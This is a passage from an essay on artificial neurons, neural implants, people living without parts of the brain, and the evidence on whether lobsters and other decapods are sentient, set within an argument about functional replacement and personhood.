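Other recent devices imitate neurons in different ways. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) describes a device that spikes irregularly as clusters of silver atoms drift between two electrodes, forming and breaking a conducting filament. By changing the voltage, the temperature or a circuit setting, the researchers made a single device emulate the spiking of neurons they had recorded in three cortical areas of awake macaques. This shows that the device can resemble living neurons, but not that it can work with them. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed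 by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) presents another design mainly as a way to make computer chips smaller and reduce their energy use.

In April 2026 a team at Northwestern University described an artificial neuron printed on flexible plastic with inks made from graphene and the semiconductor molybdenum disulfide. It can produce single spikes, spaced series of spikes and sudden bursts. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that the team placed it next to slices of mouse brain, and the living neurons fired at its pace. Timothée Levi, who builds artificial neurons at the University of Bordeaux and was not involved in the work, told Live Science that researchers can control living neurons "for a short time but not yet for a long time".

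Levi's remark points to the problem of connecting artificial neurons to living ones, which a better artificial neuron would not solve by itself. The San Diego team used glass electrodes that pierce the cell. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, judged this technique unsuitable for long-term or large-scale use. Electrodes outside the cells don't damage them by piercing, but in a living brain, injured tissue and later scar tissue separate the electrodes from the neurons. At the time of the paper, engineers could not yet record from and stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons with single-cell precision. Replacing even a small piece of cortex would require this, because each artificial neuron would have to receive signals from, and send signals to, many particular neighbours.

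### Substituting brain tissue in rats

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by imitating what a whole region does rather than what each of its cells does. In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis for the substitution of a cerebellar learning function in anesthetized rats* (2015), Hogri, Bamford and colleagues did this for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to time movements. Animals depend on the cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye.

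Researchers built a chip that implemented basic rules by which cerebellar synapses change with experience. They connected it to areas of a rat's brain that carry signals into the cerebellum and to one on the output side. After repeated pairings of a tone with a stimulus that causes blinking, the tone led the chip to trigger a blink. Nobody had programmed this response in advance, so the chip had taken over some of the learning and not just a fixed reflex. But it replaced only one simple function of the cerebellum, and the rats were under anaesthesia, so the experiment could not show whether the substitution affected what an animal feels.

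In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Berger, Hampson and colleagues used awake rats and a more demanding task. A rat pressed one of two levers, waited, and then had to press the other, so it needed to remember which lever it had pressed. The researchers recorded from two connected regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. They fitted a mathematical model that predicted the firing of CA1 neurons from the firing of CA3 neurons, and delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses. When a drug interfered with synaptic transmission in the hippocampus and the rats' performance fell, the pulses restored it. The pulses also improved the performance of rats that had not received the drug.

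This is better evidence than a restored stomach rhythm, because it concerns memory in a behaving mammal. The device is still a bypass, because the hippocampal cells stayed in place and the rest of the brain was intact. Its model also depended on recordings from a hippocampus that had once worked, whereas the cerebellar chip could learn from scratch. Researchers have since used versions of the memory device in human patients, who can report on their experience.

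Neither team tried to reproduce single neurons in detail. As with the stomach rhythm, restored performance on a task shows little about what else the original tissue did.

### Would an exact substitute have to be a neuron?

Some philosophers doubt that electronics could ever do everything a neuron does. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that living cells depend on chemical processes at a very small scale, where molecules in water constantly move at random. On his view, a computer may share a brain's organisation when both are described coarsely, but it lacks the brain's fine-grained activity. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of, and that neuroscientists keep discovering more things that neurons do.

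Besides firing, a neuron detects and releases many chemicals. Some neurons produce nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and can affect cells they have no synapses with. Neurons also grow and withdraw branches, make new proteins in response to activity, and exchange signals with the support cells around them and, partly through those cells, with blood vessels. A chip could imitate any one of these functions with an extra sensor or a small reservoir of transmitter. To do all of them for years in the space of one cell, it would have to make complicated molecules from the surrounding fluid and rebuild its own structure. A device that managed this would have a chemistry much like a neuron's, so calling it electronic would be misleading.

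The conclusion is hard to dispute if taken literally, because "everything a neuron does" includes its chemistry. Functionalists reply that most of what a neuron does is irrelevant to the mind. They hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, but they need not hold that everything the parts do matters. Neurons also give off heat and consume sugar, and few people would say that a patient had no mind just because her neurons ran on a different fuel. If only some of a neuron's activities matter to the mind, a substitute needs to reproduce only those.

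This reply is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell which activities matter, and neuroscientists don't yet have one. Spieler and colleagues note that researchers still debate which of a cell's many internal quantities are relevant even to the narrower question of how it computes. Drugs that act on neuromodulators can greatly change a person's mood and perception, so a substitute that copied only spikes would probably leave out something that matters to the mind, though it would be easier to engineer. A functionalist can answer that neuromodulators matter only because they change firing, and that a device could change its own firing in the same way. That may be right, but nobody has tested it on more than a few chemicals and a few aspects of firing.

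The choice of activities also determines what counts as a functional isomorph, a system whose parts have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs as another system's parts. A silicon isomorph of a small brain region is at least conceivable with foreseeable engineering if the parts are whole neurons and the relations are spikes, but probably not if the parts are molecules.

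The argument from cheap parts fails for mammals whichever side of this dispute is right. If Cao and Godfrey-Smith are right, simple electronics cannot replace a cortical neuron without loss of function, so the first step fails for mammals. If the functionalist is right, a good substitute preserves whatever the neuron contributed to the mind, so the second step fails.

Cao's point applies most strongly to gradual replacement, the neuron-by-neuron version of what Moravec's surgeon does. An artificial neuron among living ones has to detect and release real chemicals, because its neighbours release them and respond to them. If every part were artificial, signals on wires could replace the chemical transmitters. An engineer might therefore find it easier to build a complete artificial brain than to get through the stage at which half the neurons are alive. A functionalist could accept the finished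 system as an isomorph, but Godfrey-Smith would object that it lacked the brain's fine-grained activity.

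## People with implants, and people missing parts of the brain

Some people already meet the first premise of the argument from cheap parts. About a million people have electronics that replace the function of lost sensory cells, and some adults who have only half a brain hold normal conversations. If meeting the premise counted against being a person, it would count against all of them, yet nobody doubts that they are persons.

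Vassanelli and Mahmud use the word "neurobiohybrid" for any system in which information passes between at least one neuron and at least one device, in one or both directions. Their definition covers both laboratory tools, such as the dynamic clamp that physiologists use on lobster neurons, and clinical devices, such as cochlear implants and artificial retinas.

### Hearing and sight

In a healthy ear, sound moves the fluid inside the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear. Hair cells along the tube respond by releasing a neurotransmitter onto auditory nerve fibres, which carry spikes to the brain stem. High notes have the most effect near the entrance of the tube and low notes near its tip, so the brain can tell pitch partly from which fibres are firing. Most severe deafness comes from damage to the hair cells, but many of the nerve fibres usually survive.

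A cochlear implant does the hair cells' job electrically. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor divides it into frequency bands and measures how loud each band is from moment to moment. It sends these measurements by radio through the skin to a receiver, which drives a row of electrodes in the cochlea. Each electrode delivers pulses of current that make nearby nerve fibres fire.

A cochlear implant is a much cruder substitute for the cells it replaces than the lobster's electronic neuron was. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells supply most of the signal to the brain, through some 30,000 nerve fibres. Current implants have between 12 and 22 electrodes, so each electrode replaces 150 hair cells or more. The current also spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same fibres. In speech tests, most users do about as well with eight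 electrodes as with all of them.

The implant still works well. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (Zeng, 2022) reports one million users, who score 70 to 80 per cent on average on tests of understanding sentences in a quiet room. They find speech much harder to understand in background noise, and they struggle with music because the implant conveys pitch poorly. Adults who could once hear often describe voices as squeaky or robotic when the device is first switched on, and as more natural after months of use. Many children who are born deaf and receive an implant early learn to speak and to understand speech.

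People with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two directly. In *The Sound Quality of Cochlear Implants*, Dorman and colleagues (2017) played ordinary speech to the implant and altered speech to the normal ear, then asked listeners how well the two matched. Muffled natural speech matched better than the buzzing or whistling simulations researchers often use to illustrate how an implant sounds, and a few listeners called some muffled versions a perfect match. These listeners describe both ears as hearing, although one relies on electronics and the other on living cells.

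The cochlear implant replaces dead hair cells and bypasses any that remain. Hair cells are not strictly neurons, so a defender of the argument might object that the implant replaces no part of the nervous system. The auditory brainstem implant, however, does the work of missing nerve cells. Surgeons give it to people who have lost their auditory nerves, often because of tumours, and place its electrodes on the first relay station in the brain stem. The results are usually worse than with a cochlear implant. Most users can detect sounds and follow their rhythm, which helps with lip-reading, but many understand few words by hearing alone.

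It doesn't apply to the eye either, because the light-sensitive cells of the retina, the photoreceptors, are neurons. PRIMA is an implant for people with geographic atrophy, a form of macular degeneration that destroys the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina. According to New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries*, the optic nerve survives, as do many of the retinal neurons that once received signals from those cells. A surgeon places a chip 2 millimetres square under the damaged area. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses shines the image onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip has 378 pixels, whereas a healthy retina has hundreds of thousands of photoreceptors in an area of that size. Each pixel turns the light into a pulse of current that stimulates the retinal cells next to it. The light also powers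 the chip, so it needs no battery or cable.

*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2025) reports the main trial, in which surgeons implanted the chip in a single group of 38 patients and compared their vision with what it had been before surgery. Of the 32 who completed the assessment at 12 months, 26 could read at least 10 more letters on an eye chart, which is 81 per cent of those assessed and 68 per cent of everyone who had the operation. The average gain was 25.5 letters, according to Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential*, and 84 per cent said they used the device for reading at home. But 19 of the 38 had surgical complications, and average acuity at the end was still about 20/400, so a typical user had to stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 400.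 The manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), has since announced that the benefit persisted at 36 months.

PRIMA is the clearest human case of step 1, since it replaces dead photoreceptors, which are neurons, with a small chip that sends signals to the cells they used to supply. Function returns only in part, so someone could object that this is not replacement "without loss of function". But the lobster experiment counted as a success because one rhythm came back, even though the electronic neuron had no dopamine receptors and could not adjust itself. By the same standard, restoring the ability to read a page is also a success.

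### A memory device in the hippocampus

The hippocampus lies deep inside the brain, unlike the photoreceptors and hair cells, which are at the edge of the nervous system. The group that restored memory performance in rats has tried a similar hippocampal device in human patients. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. They fitted the same kind of model as in the rats, using recordings of each patient's CA3 and CA1 neurons during a picture memory test. They then delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as weak electrical pulses while the patient looked at a new picture.

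Eight patients received this stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). In one test, they saw a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five others. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent. In another, they tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35 per cent. Both figures are relative to each patient's usual performance, so a patient who normally got 50 out of 100 right would get about 68.

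Later results are less impressive. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. Those with no history of head injury got 81 per cent of delayed recognition trials right with model-based stimulation and 71 per cent without it. Patients with mild or serious head injuries also gained about 10 percentage points. The paper concludes that stimulation helped injured patients more, but its combined figures show nearly equal gains in all three groups. The researchers also raised the average by leaving out pictures of buildings, because stimulation based on one of their two models had always made performance on those pictures worse. The best evidence that the pattern itself matters is that patients with serious head injuries did worse in control trials with a random or mismatched pattern, when their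 score fell from 71 to 60 per cent.

In 2024 the group tested fixed patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or tools. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, report that three of 14 patients did better overall and four did worse. Five of the six patients who had impaired memory and electrodes on both sides improved on at least one kind of picture. Each comparison had a statistical power of about 10 per cent, so most real effects would have been missed. The patient codes suggest that 12 of the 14 had also taken part in the 2022 study, so the trials cannot be pooled as if they were independent. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, write that nobody has yet established how far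 the original effect generalises.

In these trials, the hippocampal memory prosthesis added pulses to the signals of CA3 and CA1, which were still in place and active. Hampson told Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center that the device works "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". Researchers often call it a bypass, which describes the aim and not what it did in these patients. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a meeting on brain stimulation, defines such a prosthesis as a system that bypasses damaged tissue. The patients did not keep the device, because their doctors removed the electrodes after locating the seizures.

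### Living without a cerebellum or a hemisphere

Some people lack a large part of the brain and have no device in its place. The most striking example, by number of neurons, is a missing cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain*, counted cells in the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons, of which 69 billion were in the cerebellum. Four brains are a small sample, but the cerebellum's share, about 80 per cent, is so high that a moderate error would still leave it with most of the neurons.

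*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital in China with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Her speech had been hard to understand until she was six, she had not walked unaided until she was seven, and she had never been able to walk steadily. As an adult she had slightly slurred speech, a mild intellectual impairment and moderate problems with movement, but she understood what people said to her. She was married and had a daughter.

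Her 69 billion missing neurons had never formed, and the rest of her brain had developed without them, whereas a stroke destroys neurons that already exist. Her case may be milder than most. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a report on a different patient, notes that many people with the condition die early, that data on survivors are sparse and inconsistent, and that most patients have some remnants of the cerebellum. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a human being can be a person without a cerebellum. The chip in the rat experiments partly imitated the cerebellum, so even a perfect version would have replaced a structure that a person can do without.

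The cerebral cortex is a harder case because most neuroscientists think that human experience depends on it. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove one cerebral hemisphere or cut all its connections to the other, usually in childhood. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who had this surgery, one at three months old and the others between the ages of four and eleven. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118, on a scale where the population average is 100, and five of the six scored above 100. Two of those five had lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. Scores for perceptual reasoning were lower, from 72 to 95.

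The researchers scanned the six at rest and measured how closely activity rose and fell together in 200 patches of the remaining cortex. In healthy people these patches form a few networks whose members are active together. All six patients had the usual networks, with connections of normal strength inside each. But in four of the six, the connections between networks were stronger than in 95 per cent of a comparison group of 1,482 people. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that these stronger connections might be how one hemisphere compensates for the loss of the other, although six patients are too few to show whether they help. In their preliminary data, the patients with the most cognitive difficulty had the strongest connections between networks, which counts against this idea.

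The researchers chose these patients because they were doing well, so their scores are not typical of people who have had the operation. Most are weak on one side of the body and blind in half of their visual field. In Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections*, Kliemann calls the patients' cognitive abilities remarkably high for people missing half the brain tissue, but adds that they do have challenges.

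This is possible even when the damage happens in adulthood, so it does not depend entirely on a child's brain being able to reorganise itself. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who had a large stroke as an adult, after which surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere. Six years later he was high-functioning, and the networks in his remaining hemisphere showed the same increase in links as those of Kliemann's patients. His single case is weak evidence about what usually happens to adults.

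Operations that disconnect a hemisphere are harder to interpret than those that remove it, because they leave living tissue in the skull. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) found that disconnected hemispheres still have activity in a network that is normally busiest when a person is resting or daydreaming. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* studied two patients. Blood flow in their disconnected hemispheres was 37 and 76 per cent of the healthy average, and the researchers infer that these hemispheres have a reduced level of consciousness. A disconnected hemisphere cannot report any experience, because the patient speaks using the other one. In some of these patients, it may therefore have a separate, dim stream of experience. Patients who had a hemisphere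 completely removed do not raise this problem, so they are better evidence that one hemisphere is enough.

Of Kliemann's six participants, four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left, which shows that neither hemisphere is necessary as long as the other is there. It does not follow that a person could do without both, just as a plane that can fly on either of its two engines cannot fly without any. The same caution applies to any argument that considers the parts of the brain one at a time and finds each dispensable.

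### Children born without most of the cortex

A rare condition called hydranencephaly is close to a natural test of losing both hemispheres. The child is born with a brain stem but with fluid in place of most of the cortex, usually because of severe damage in the womb, such as from a blocked blood supply. Some of these children live for years. Doctors have often assumed that they are in a vegetative state, sometimes awake but never aware of anything.

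The neuroscientist Björn Merker (2007) disputed this in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. He had read more than 26,000 messages in an internet group for the children's parents and carers, and had spent a week with five of the families. He reports that the children smile and laugh, fuss when something displeases them, prefer certain people, toys and tunes, and sometimes act on their own initiative, for example by kicking to make a toy sound. He concludes that they are conscious, and that the upper brain stem is enough for a basic form of consciousness. In his theory, the upper brain stem combines information about an animal's surroundings, its needs and its possible next actions, and the cortex adds detail. He also cites operations in which patients under local anaesthetic stayed conscious and kept talking while the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large areas of their cortex.

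Critics reply that many of these children have some cortex left, often at the back or on the underside of the brain, and that it might be responsible for the behavior their parents see. Merker answers that the surviving cortex does not match the children's abilities. They often respond better to sounds than to sights, although visual cortex is more likely to survive than auditory cortex. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the surviving cortex may have taken on functions that a scan of its location would not show.

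The behaviour is also open to interpretation. Most of Merker's evidence comes from parents, who have every reason to look for signs of recognition. Even if their descriptions are accurate, the children may not feel anything when they smile or cry, because circuits in the brain stem can produce both without the cortex. The psychologist Anton Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, a commentary on Merker's paper, accepts that the brain stem is crucial for being awake but holds that experience and perception require the cortex and the thalamus, the relay station beneath it. Finally, a brain stem that has developed without a cortex may have taken on work that it does not do in other people, so Merker's conclusions about the normal brain stem could be wrong even if the children are conscious.

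None of these replies shows that the children feel nothing. When babies laugh at a favourite tune and fuss at an unfamiliar one, people infer that they have feelings. The reason for not inferring the same about these children is the theory that feeling requires a cortex, which is the point in dispute. Merker's view is therefore worth taking seriously, though the evidence falls well short of proving it. The children are not persons in Locke's sense, since they show no sign of a life story or of plans, but few people would conclude that it is all right to hurt them.

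### The lobster and the human compared

The closest human parallel to the lobster's pacemaker neuron is the breathing pacemaker, which stimulates the phrenic nerves at a steady rate. Normally, a central pattern generator in the brain stem produces the rhythm of breathing and sends it to the diaphragm through these nerves. In a rare inherited disorder, congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, the brain stem does not drive breathing properly, above all during sleep, and some patients have a pacemaker to replace the missing drive. In people with an injury high in the spinal cord, the generator still works but its signals no longer reach the diaphragm, and the same kind of device bypasses the injury. The actor Christopher Reeve received a pacemaker for his diaphragm in 2003, and nobody thought that it revealed anything about whether he was a person. These devices are much simpler than the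 San Diego circuit because they do not respond to the neurons they replace or to their neighbours.

These cases allow a more general reply to the argument. If someone can lose a part of the nervous system completely and still be a person, then the rest of the nervous system is enough to make her one. Replacing the lost part with a device doesn't change the rest, unless the device does some harm. She is therefore still a person, whether the device is cheap or expensive and whether or not it has experiences of its own. This holds for the photoreceptors, the cerebellum and either hemisphere. It also holds for the lobster's stomach neurons, if lobsters have experiences at all, because there is no reason to think that those experiences depend on the neurons that control how it grinds and filters its food.

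A defender could retreat to a claim about evidence. Perhaps replaceable parts only make it less likely that a creature has a mind, and in a human being the evidence of speech and memory outweighs this. But an observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true. In the notation of probability, with *R* for "simple electronics can replace some part of this creature's nervous system" and *M* for "this creature has a mind", the odds change by the factor

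$$\frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Human beings are the only creatures that everyone agrees have minds, and *R* is true of them. If *R* is about as likely in creatures with minds as in creatures without, learning that *R* is true of lobsters should change hardly anyone's opinion about whether they have minds. The reply doesn't help to show that lobsters do have minds, either. People know that a woman with a cochlear implant is a person because she talks, remembers and makes plans, and an implant does not make a lobster more like her in those respects.

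The reply covers only parts of the brain that someone can lose and still be a person. A stroke that destroys a small area of the upper brain stem can cause a permanent coma, while Yu's patient was able to bring up a child despite lacking four fifths of the brain's neurons. Location evidently matters much more than the number of cells. If electronics could replace an area like the one in the brain stem, the rest of the brain would no longer be enough by itself to sustain a person, and we would have to ask what the device contributed.

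No implant has replaced a part of the brain that consciousness depends on. Cochlear and retinal implants send signals to a brain that is otherwise complete. Experimental memory implants work alongside the hippocampus. Even replacing the whole hippocampus would not be the right test, because Henry Molaison was plainly conscious after surgery in 1953 removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. He could hardly form new lasting memories, but he could talk about his childhood.

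Implants in the visual cortex come closer to replacing neurons. Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex*, stimulated the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years, and she saw points of light and could recognise some letters. But her visual cortex was still alive, and the electrodes only supplied it with input. A real replacement would have to take over from cortex whose loss had removed a kind of experience. Some people, for example, see only in shades of grey after damage to a small area on the underside of the visual cortex. No surgeon has yet replaced that tissue with electronics, so nobody knows whether such a patient would report seeing colours again. Even that report would need careful interpretation, because people with brain damage can be mistaken about what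 they experience.

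## Whether a lobster is sentient

The neuron that the San Diego team replaced helps drive a lobster's stomach, so evidence about whether lobsters can feel anything has to come from their brains, senses and behaviour instead.

A lobster's central nervous system is a chain of ganglia. The brain is at the front, near the eyes. Nerve bundles run from it around the gullet to a second ganglion underneath, and a nerve cord with further ganglia runs from there along the underside of the body to the tail. The stomatogastric ganglion is outside this chain. It sits on top of the stomach and connects to the brain only through small ganglia near the gullet. Reference works often put a lobster's total at about 100,000 neurons. That figure is rough and may be much too low, but the stomatogastric ganglion's 30 or so neurons are well under 1 per cent of any plausible total.

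Lobsters, crabs, crayfish and shrimps are decapods, an order of ten-legged crustaceans. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) describes three main regions in the decapod brain. One deals mostly with sight, another with smell and touch from the first pair of antennae, and another with signals from the second pair, the mouthparts and the rest of the body. Other structures combine this information. Crabs seem to combine it mostly in their hemiellipsoid bodies, which resemble a part of the insect brain involved in learning and memory. Lobsters have small hemiellipsoid bodies but large accessory lobes, which receive information from sight, smell and touch.

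### Eight criteria

The UK government commissioned the review to help it decide whether animal welfare law should cover decapods, as well as octopuses and their relatives. Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies and assessed each group of animals against eight criteria. They rated their confidence that each group meets each criterion, based on the amount and quality of the evidence.

| Criterion | True crabs | Clawed lobsters and crayfish | Spiny lobsters |
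|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | High | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Has nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Drugs such as painkillers, or the body's own signalling chemicals, change its response to harm | Very high | Very high | Low |
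| 5. Weighs harm against reward in deciding what to do | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Tends or guards the injured part of its body | Very high | Low | Low |
| 7. Learns to link a neutral stimulus with harm, or learns new ways to avoid harm | High | Medium | Medium |
| 8. Seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Meeting at least seven criteria with high or very high confidence counts as very strong evidence of sentience. Meeting five or six with that confidence counts as strong evidence, three or four as substantial, and two as "some evidence". True crabs meet five, clawed lobsters and crayfish three, and spiny lobsters two. The San Diego team used spiny lobsters, the group with the weakest evidence of the three. Both criteria that spiny lobsters meet are anatomical, and an animal that felt nothing could easily meet the first.

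A low rating means there is little good evidence either way. Birch and colleagues found no case in which a group of decapods clearly failed a criterion. For comparison, they write that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. They also call the grading a rule of thumb, because some criteria matter more than others. Meeting the eighth is especially strong evidence, and every decapod group has the lowest rating on it.

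Some of the high ratings rest on indirect evidence. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, a 2018 review, describes it as surprising that nobody had yet identified a nociceptor in any crustacean. Birch and colleagues still had high confidence, partly because insects, worms and snails have nociceptors. Four decapods, including a spiny lobster, also have active genes for proteins like those that detect harmful stimuli in other animals. Fruit flies without one of these proteins, called "painless", no longer avoid damaging heat.

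The very high rating for clawed lobsters on criterion 4 comes from evidence about their relatives, the crayfish. In a study of 267 crayfish, those given electric shocks avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze and had more serotonin in their brains. Injecting serotonin into unshocked crayfish also made them avoid the light, and a human anti-anxiety drug made shocked crayfish explore the lit arms again.

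### Shelter against shock

A simple reflex should not change with what else the animal stands to gain or lose. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested this in a 2008 experiment on shore crabs, which hide from gulls under rocks by day. In each of 20 trials, they put a crab in the lit part of a small tank and gave it two minutes to enter a dark shelter at the other end. Entering the shelter triggered a shock lasting a fifth of a second through wires around the crab's hind legs, except in the groups set to 0 volts. The 60 crabs were split into six groups of ten, with the shock set to 0, 6 or 12 volts and the light either dim (180 lux) or bright (2,060 lux).

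In the first trial, 57 of the 60 crabs entered the shelter. In later trials, crabs that had received shocks entered less often, especially at 12 volts, and crabs in bright light entered more often than crabs in dim light. Both effects were clear in the last five trials. Six of the 20 crabs in the 12-volt groups left the shelter after a shock, while none of the other 40 left it. Shocked crabs also hesitated longer before entering and spent more of their time in the light pressing against the tank walls or trying to climb them.

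Barr and Elwood's data show that light and earlier shocks each influenced whether a crab entered the shelter, which is slightly weaker than their conclusion that the crabs traded one need against the other. Part of the effect of light has nothing to do with shocks, because crabs in dim light that never received a shock also came to use the shelter less, perhaps because the researchers picked up every crab after each trial. Barr and Elwood also report that the effect of the shock depended on the light. But they list 162 degrees of freedom for that test, roughly the number of independent observations behind it, when comparing 60 crabs in six groups allows only 54. In the last five trials, where they use 54, the dependence was not significant (p = 0.125). The effect of earlier shocks is still enough to rule out a fixed reflex, because a crab that stays outside is responding to a shock that is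 no longer happening.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments that delivered shocks of rising voltage inside the shell. Crabs in a preferred kind of shell stayed in it until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, and those in a less preferred kind until 15.0. Birch and colleagues point out that this difference is only just significant (p = 0.0465), and only in a test that looks for a difference in one direction. The more usual two-directional test gives p = 0.093. The shells also differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crabs in the less preferred kind.

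A later experiment varied the smell of the water instead. In water that smelled of a predator, 41 per cent of the crabs abandoned their shells, compared with 80 per cent in water with another smell and 95 per cent in water with no added smell. The crabs seemed to be weighing the shock against the danger outside. However, the undiluted smell of mussels, which are food, also kept crabs in their shells. Birch and colleagues therefore gave hermit crabs only a medium rating on criterion 5.

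### Recordings from the crab brain

In *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024), Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues looked for nociceptors more directly. They injected 20 shore crabs with drugs that stopped their limbs from moving, but gave no anaesthetic because it might have dulled the responses. They then cut a small window in each crab's shell and placed electrodes in the brain or in the nerve bundle that links it to the rest of the body. They applied 0.1 to 5 per cent acetic acid to the eyes, both pairs of antennae and the soft joints of the legs and claws. They also pressed these places with fine hairs that each exert a known force.

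They recorded 121 responses to acid and 34 to touch. Touch produced a stronger but shorter burst of activity than acid did. The antennae responded to acid but not to touch. Mussel juice produced no response anywhere, which suggests that the crabs' nerves were not simply responding to taste. Sites treated with 5 per cent acid stopped responding to anything, probably because the acid had damaged them.

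These recordings fill part of the gap in the evidence for criterion 1. They also help with criterion 3, since the signals reached the brain, although the electrodes were not in the regions that combine information from different senses. The main weakness is that each electrode picked up many neurons at once, so no single cell can be identified as a nociceptor. Some leg joints responded to a force of 0.008 grams, far below the 0.6 grams that Kasiouras and colleagues give as the threshold in humans, so many of the responses to force may have been to ordinary touch. The responses to acid are better evidence of nociception, but a nervous system can detect damage without any feeling of pain.

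In *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026) gave Norway lobsters, a clawed species, a ten-second electric shock in water. They then counted tail flips, a rapid escape movement. All 13 lobsters without a drug flipped their tails, typically about ten times. Only 7 of 13 did so after an hour in water containing the local anaesthetic lidocaine, and 3 of 13 after an injection of aspirin. The drugs did not reduce the lobsters' general activity, so sedation is an unlikely explanation.

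Still, lidocaine blocks channels that all kinds of neurons use to fire, so it might have weakened the escape movement directly. The aspirin's solvent contained alcohol, and no group received an injection of the solvent alone. After the shock, the lobsters behaved much like others that the researchers had only handled. A reflex could therefore explain this result more easily than it could explain the crabs' avoidance of the shelter.

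### Reasons for doubt, and replies

Sceptics can point out that reflexes often look like reactions to pain. A severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid but not from a gentle touch, and a person who touches a hot stove starts to withdraw the hand before feeling anything. Tail flips could be reflexes too. But some decapods change their behaviour long after the stimulus has ended. Shore crabs that received shocks in one of two shelters learned to use the other. Hermit crabs that had received shocks in their shells were more ready to move into a new one, even a day later.

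A sceptic can accept all this and answer that flexible behaviour doesn't require feeling either. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, tolerates more danger when it is hungry, and this can happen simply because hunger makes it less sensitive to threats. The experiments with crabs show that decapods have more than reflexes, but they do not show that crabs feel anything. Behavioural experiments on rats do not show feeling either, but rats have brains built much like human ones, which makes feeling the natural explanation for their behaviour. Lobster brains are too different from ours to support the same inference.

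Another objection is that researchers have tested very few of the roughly 15,000 decapod species. Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, note that knowledge of nociception in a whole phylum often comes from a handful of species. Birch and colleagues reply that much of the evidence about mammals comes from the laboratory rat, and nobody asks for separate proof for every other mammal. This reply is partly convincing, but all mammals share a cortex with the same basic layers, whereas decapod brains vary a great deal. Drugs seem to have different effects even among true crabs. Morphine made one species react less to shocks without obviously impairing its movement, but it left shore crabs limp. Inferring from crabs to spiny lobsters is reasonable, but riskier than inferring from rats to cats.

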